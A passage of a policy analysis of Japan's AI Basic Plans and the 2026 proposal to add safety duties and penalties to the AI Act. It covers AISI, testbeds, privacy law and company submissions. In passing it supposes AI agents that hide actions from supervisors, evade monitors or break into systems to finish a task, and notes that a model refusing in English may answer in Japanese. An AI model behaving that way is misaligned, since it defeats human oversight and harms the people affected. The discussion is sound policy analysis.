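Separately from AISI's work, both Plans call for "evaluation platforms and testbeds" to assess the performance and trustworthiness of AI objectively. A testbed is a controlled setting where developers can test a system under realistic conditions. It might be a mock ward with wet floors, moving people and poor light for a care robot, or a fixed set of Japanese medical questions with answers checked by doctors for a language model.

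The wording of this item is the same in both Plans. The Cabinet Office leads it, with the communications, education and industry ministries. It belongs to the pillar on developing AI, so the testbeds are mainly for people who want to build better products. The same pillar covers developing and evaluating AI suited to Japanese culture and customs.

In the Japanese draft of the second Plan, which the Cabinet Office put to the Headquarters on 10 July, the testbeds are to measure 信頼性 (*shinraisei*). The English versions obscure how broad this term is by translating it as "reliability" in one passage and "trustworthiness" in another. A system is reliable if it does the same job correctly time after time. People would probably expect more of a trustworthy system, such as fairness, honesty and resistance to misuse. A testbed can measure reliability fairly directly, but a good score would not show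 that criminals cannot misuse the system.

### Work with foreign institutes and standards bodies

AISI belongs to an international network of similar institutes. In the first Plan, the Cabinet promised only to use the network. In the second, it specifies exchanges of views on evaluation and standards with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government also wants to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on misuse, as Jiji Press reported when the draft appeared in June.

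This cooperation could partly make up for AISI's weak position. American and British evaluators are closer to the leading developers, and they can share methods even where they cannot share confidential results. In return, AISI can offer testing in Japanese, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. However, the Plan commits the institutes only to exchanging views, not to joint tests or shared access to models.

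Under both Plans, the industry ministry helps write AI standards at a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. These standards are voluntary, but they can matter when buyers write them into contracts. A common standard for red teaming would also make results from different countries easier to compare.

In the Cabinet Office's English version of the second Plan, AISI's work includes "the formulation of international regulations and standards". The word "regulations" is a misleading translation of 規格 (*kikaku*), which normally means a technical specification. The phrase therefore gives AISI a role in helping to write norms for engineers, not in making international law.

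The Cabinet also wants Japan, which led the Hiroshima AI Process, to lead international discussions on the governance of frontier AI, take part in the United Nations' work and host an AI summit "at an early date". On military AI, it will seek to balance humanitarian and security concerns. A Tokyo centre for experts from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, will support practical projects. Much of the rest of its diplomatic plans concerns partnerships with Southeast Asia and developing countries, including help for Japanese AI companies selling there.

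The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the draft puts the strengthening of AISI under this international heading, although in the Plan itself it is a domestic measure. This may be an accident of layout, but it fits a plan in which AISI has more to gain from foreign partners than from any power over developers at home. The Cabinet does not offer a position to take into these discussions, such as a proposal that countries agree on which dangerous capabilities to test for or when to delay a release.

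### Catastrophic risk in the two Plans

The first Plan hardly addresses catastrophic risks, those that could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to a whole society. The Cabinet names cyberattacks as a risk to national security, but does not mention chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons or treat frontier AI as a source of danger. It does call AI "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Although the term often comes with a warning about weapons, the Plan uses it to present a benefit, as AI is to contribute to national security technologies and peacebuilding.

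The second Plan addresses catastrophic risk more seriously than the first. It refers to worldwide concern about the "complex and increasingly serious risks" of advanced AI and to the "serious risks" posed by frontier AI, and it adds CBRNE terrorism to the crimes the police must prepare for.

The Plan's measures on these risks are narrower than its wording suggests. The item on "serious risks" commits the government only to strengthening its cyber defences. The item on CBRNE terrorism gives one example of a response, improving the handling of AI-related cyber incidents. That would help if someone hacked into a chemical plant, but it would not address the use of a chatbot to learn how to culture a pathogen. The health ministry is not among the bodies responsible for the item, even though hospitals might be the first to detect a biological attack.

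Japan has other laws and agencies for dangerous materials, and the Plan does not need to repeat them. But AI raises the separate question of whether a particular model makes it easier to produce weapons from those materials. AISI is the obvious body to answer it, but the Cabinet does not connect AISI's work with the Plan's item on terrorism.

### Loss of human control

Neither English version discusses AI systems that escape human control, pursue goals their developers did not intend or become far more intelligent than people. The Japanese drafts do not discuss these possibilities either, so the translators did not leave them out.

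Some passages of the Plan come close to discussing catastrophic risk. The Cabinet wants developers to build "control functions" into the design of models, and it warns that chains of malfunctions could cause large-scale failures. A footnote on human responsibility describes three arrangements under discussion: people take part directly in each task, supervise a process that AI carries out, or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool. All three assume that the system will accept supervision. The footnote is about dividing work between people and machines, and does not cover an agent that hides its actions from its supervisor.

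The nearest case is the autonomous cyberattack, which the second Plan gives as its example of a national security risk. But the corresponding measures are for attacks that "maliciously use AI", which implies a person with bad intentions. An agent that broke into a system because that was the quickest way to finish an innocent task would cause similar damage without a malicious user.

The Cabinet also observes that "AI creating AI" has become possible, because AI can now write software. People who worry about losing control of AI often base their concern on this possibility, since AI that improves AI could advance too fast for anyone to supervise. In the Plan, the Cabinet lists it among technical advances, next to the ability to process images and sound, and draws no conclusion about risk from it.

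AISI could still test for such behaviour. An agent that evades its monitors might well threaten national security, and AISI's guidelines are to cover agentic AI. AISI and the ministries that direct it decide whether to run such tests.

### What changed between June and July

The English draft of the second Plan, which Japan's Cabinet Office published on 19 June 2026, already mentioned CBRNE terrorism, the "serious risks" and all of AISI's new tasks. The most visible change in the July English version is that "high-performance AI" usually becomes "highly capable frontier AI". This probably reflects a more specific translation rather than a new focus on the most advanced models, because the Japanese drafts of June and 10 July both use 高性能AI, literally "high-performance AI". The Cabinet could still have changed the word in the four days between the 10 July draft and the final version.

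A change in the opposite direction appears only in the Japanese text. In June, the Japanese term for agentic AI was 自律行動型AI, or "autonomously acting AI". By 10 July it had become エージェント型AI, or "agent-type AI". The new term is closer to international usage, but the old one made it clearer to ordinary readers what these systems do.

The English versions also leave out some of the risks in the Japanese. The July draft in Japanese twice mentions deepfakes as a misuse of AI, but the English version of the second Plan does not mention them. The Japanese text of the first Plan that Japan's Cabinet Office put to the Headquarters in December 2025 lists anxiety about jobs and the economy among the social risks. The English list omits this, which makes the second Plan's concern about employment look newer than it was.

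## Does the Plan give risk as much weight as promotion?

Both Plans are mostly about promotion, although the second gives risk somewhat more weight than the first. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on whether companies cooperate when nobody can compel them to. In November 2026 a government working group reported that some had not, and proposed adding duties and penalties to the AI Act.

### Counting the initiatives

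Each pillar of the Plan ends with a numbered list of "specific initiatives", which makes a rough count possible. The English versions from Japan's Cabinet Office give these totals:

| Pillar | First Plan | Second Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt AI | 15 | 18 |
| Create AI | 17 | 26 |
| Enhance AI Trustworthiness (governance) | 12 | 17 |
| – domestic measures only | 6 | 10 |
| Collaborate with AI | 19 | 19 |
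| All initiatives | 63 | 80 |

Governance's share of the initiatives rose from 19% to 21%. The share for its domestic measures, which include most of the work on misuse and evaluation, rose from about 10% to 12.5%. But the pillar on developing AI gained more initiatives than governance did, nine compared with five.

The count is crude, partly because the Cabinet repeats one measure in the first Plan and two in the second, though leaving out the repeats changes governance's share by less than a percentage point. The Cabinet's choice of pillar for each measure affects the count more. One of the first Plan's six domestic governance measures was to promote the use of AI for security, which the Cabinet moved to the adoption pillar in the second. Some of the international governance measures help Japanese AI companies sell abroad. On the other hand, the fourth pillar contains measures on liability,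 intellectual property and jobs that are clearly about risk. Adding these fourth-pillar measures to the domestic governance measures gives 9 of 63 in the first Plan and 14 of 80 in the second, or about 14% and 18%.

The initiatives also differ greatly in size. All of Project YATA-Shield counts as one, and so does a single sentence on using AI to discover drugs.

The Plan's general principles are perhaps a better guide to what the Cabinet would choose if the two aims conflicted. The Plan describes governance as a way to create good conditions for adoption and innovation. The second Plan adds only one principle to the first Plan's three, and it is about "trying first" without insisting on infallibility or following precedent. Organisations are still expected to proceed step by step, but the new principle mainly encourages people to use AI.

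Safety received somewhat more attention in the preparations for the second Plan. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 discussion paper listed six themes for the revision, starting with investment targets and ending with strengthening AISI. Working groups had discussed AISI at three meetings, as many as they had held on investment.

### What the Plans reveal about money

Neither Plan gives a budget for governance. A footnote in the second gives projections of public and private investment up to fiscal year 2040. The English sentence is garbled, but the projections appear to total about ¥100 trillion: ¥23.1 trillion for AI built for particular industries, ¥10.5 trillion for AI in robots and other machines, and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors.

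The only spending figure for safety in either Plan is the British institute's initial budget of about ¥20 billion. If Japan spent that much on AISI every year until 2040, the total would be about ¥300 billion, or 0.3% of the projected investment.

This comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Chip factories cost far more than evaluators, some of the ¥100 trillion is private money, and ministries may pay for safety work from budgets that the Plan does not mention. Still, the Cabinet gives a long-term projection for investment but no figure for governance.

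### Personal data: looser consent rules and new penalties

The aims of promoting AI and limiting risk conflicted directly over personal data law, and the government eased the law to boost AI development. Parliament passed the change on 10 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), four days before the Cabinet adopted the second Plan.

The exemption from consent treats AI development as a kind of statistics, presumably because a developer training a model, like a statistician, looks for patterns across many people and makes no decision about any one of them. A supermarket chain could share purchase records without consent with a developer building a model to forecast demand, but not with a lender that wants to check individual customers.

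The comparison with statistics is imperfect, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them later, while an average does not normally reveal what any one person bought. The Personal Information Protection Commission still has to write the detailed rules, which may determine how much protection people have in practice.

People can no longer refuse in advance, but the state can punish a company that breaks the conditions. That may be a reasonable exchange, since few people read consent forms carefully. But people who never agreed to the transfer may not know it took place and so can't easily complain about misuse, which means enforcement will depend on the commission finding breaches itself.

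The Cabinet put the measure in the adoption pillar, which seems right because the measure's main purpose is to supply data to developers. The penalties are there to make this acceptable.

### The case for voluntary rules

The government started with light regulation, on the advice of its own panels. In the interim report that preceded the AI Act, the government's AI council and its study group on regulation (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) recommended combining existing laws with guidelines. Laws for particular industries would cover AI in essential services, and the state would investigate problems and give advice. The study group had met seven times since July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others.

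The case for this approach is stronger in Japan than in a country where AI is already widely used. Japan has a shrinking workforce, and the Cabinet admits in the second Plan that the gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. If compliance costs delay a care robot or a tool for overworked doctors, people lose benefits they may badly need. Existing law already covers fraud, defamation and unsafe products, so a general AI law could add paperwork without prohibiting much that is currently legal.

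In its white paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (19 May 2026), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) tries to move away from the choice between more regulation and less by calling for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". This is a sensible aim, because a hospital may be more willing to buy AI that somebody has checked. But trust also depends on what happens to suppliers that break their promises, and a purely voluntary system has no good way to deal with them.

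Low adoption in Japan is also a poor argument for neglecting the risks of frontier AI, because the danger depends on what a model can do and who has access to it. A criminal can use a foreign model to attack a Japanese power company that has never bought any AI.

On 23 June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that the consultation on the draft of the second Plan lasted less than a week. It asked for about a month, and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines of December 2025. The short deadline would presumably have been even harder to meet for a small group representing victims of deepfakes than for a federation with its own policy department.

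### Why the government reopened the AI Act

The study group recommended that the government keep examining the system to deal with future risks, and never promised that voluntary rules would be enough. The AI Act also requires a review of how the law is working. In October 2026 the government set up a working group on the subject under its expert panel on AI strategy.

The group's seven members are three academics, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. None comes from a consumer organisation. Their support for penalties is more striking because one would not expect such a group to be hostile to business.

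At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that Article 16 inquiries worked in some cases but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They said it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely, because Article 16 covers cases in which someone's rights have already been violated. They also said that industry-specific laws apply when a business uses AI, which leaves model development and testing largely uncovered.

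Other comments cautioned against having the AI Act cover every problem that involves AI. Members warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and worried that rules the state could not enforce abroad would mainly burden Japanese firms.

On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told other governments at an international meeting on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the AI Act and related rules. Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for digital affairs and AI strategy, told reporters the next day that Japan would use AISI's expertise to deepen cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing. He also repeated the aim of hosting an AI summit soon. As Furukawa described it, Japan's position was mainly a promise about its own law, with little about what other countries should do.

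In its outline, circulated on 18 November, the working group said that some businesses had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, 日本時事新聞 reported the next day. The group did not name the businesses or the inquiries. This is the most direct evidence against relying on cooperation, because it comes from the government's own experience with the law. But it is rather thin, since it could describe a company that ignored an email or one that hid a serious danger.

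### What the outline would change

The working group wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such is not appropriate, and that Japan need not change its basic policy of promoting both. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover most risks.

The exception is for highly capable AI and a few severe dangers: cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI behaving unexpectedly in a way that seriously disrupts society. Neither Plan discusses a loss of control over AI, so the bill could go further than they do on this point. Kyodo, in a report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the threat of AI going out of control as a reason for the amendment.

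The outline has five elements:

- Providers must take measures to keep their AI safe.
- They must report serious harm, and the state can demand further information.
- The state can recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them.
- Providers face penalties if they breach the reporting duty or an order.
- AISI gets a larger role.

The penalties are "indirect", meaning that a provider would risk one only if it defied officials who had asked it for information or told it what to fix. If a company offered a model that would help almost anyone break into a hospital's network, it would have failed in its duty, but officials could not punish it for that failure alone.

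This protects a developer that makes an honest mistake, and it lets officials adapt their demands to dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written. It would also deal with the refusals that the working group described. But a company could save money on safety until officials noticed, then comply without paying a penalty. That may be tolerable for a slow-moving problem, but a cyberattack could do much of its damage before the state finished writing its recommendation. Members of the group had discussed emergency orders and direct penalties in October, but the group chose the milder design.

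The new powers would also not cover many of the problems in the Plan. Deepfakes, ordinary fraud and copyright disputes would stay under existing laws and voluntary rules. If the companies that refused to cooperate did so in an inquiry into one of these problems, the amendment might not help officials facing the same refusal again.

### Fines and foreign companies

On 27 November the expert panel outlined a draft bill, which the government wants to finalise early and submit to parliament, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports that the government is aiming for the ordinary session of 2027. The article also gives details that were missing from the outline of 18 November, so they need some caution:

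- fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders
- up to a year in prison for individuals
- on-site inspections
- public naming of companies that ignore recommendations or orders

A fine of that size would mean little to a leading AI developer. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to a comparison prepared for the working group. The maximum civil penalty under US state laws such as California's is $1 million, so Japan's would be closer to the American figure. A large company may worry more about being named publicly, particularly if it sells to Japanese banks or ministries.

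The working group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" fall under the rules if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. Covering them is essential because most models that could do catastrophic damage come from abroad. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all took part in the government's hearings, so officials at least know whom to contact. An order would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no office, staff or customers in Japan, and harder still with an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify. Members raised this last problem in October, but the outline does not solve it.

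A Japanese company that builds someone else's model into its own product would generally not have the heavier duties, because the working group considers it more reasonable for the original provider to make the model safe. Small firms would then not have to test systems they cannot inspect, but a firm can make a safe model dangerous by connecting it to the wrong equipment.

### What the companies asked for

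The government heard from six companies on 11 November and published the submissions of all but OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI. Three of the four published submissions differ in ways that match the companies' commercial positions fairly closely.

Anthropic said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported government oversight and binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and asked Japan to count its reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty. A company that already produces such reports would find these rules easier to follow than a competitor that doesn't, though that doesn't make the rules bad.

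Google was more wary, advising against rigid regulation and against duties that apply before a company offers a model. It said incident reporting should cover little beyond cases that have caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights.

The Japanese developer SB Intuitions accepted that the state might need reports, but wanted trade secrets protected and the reports limited to what was necessary. Its main concern was that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the cost.

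The working group accepted much of this. It promised to align the rules with those of other countries, protect confidential information and avoid duplicate reporting. But it did not accept Google's narrow view of when the state needs information. It thinks officials must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm is likely, as well as after it has happened. This would fill the gap members had found in Article 16.

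The group has yet to decide how capable a model must be before the duties apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California and some other American states set their threshold at 10²⁶. Computation is easy to measure, and developers can tell in advance whether a model will reach the threshold. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss more of them over time. At the October meeting, members suggested also classifying models by measured capability. That would be a better test of danger, but AISI would have to evaluate models well enough for its results to determine a company's legal duties.
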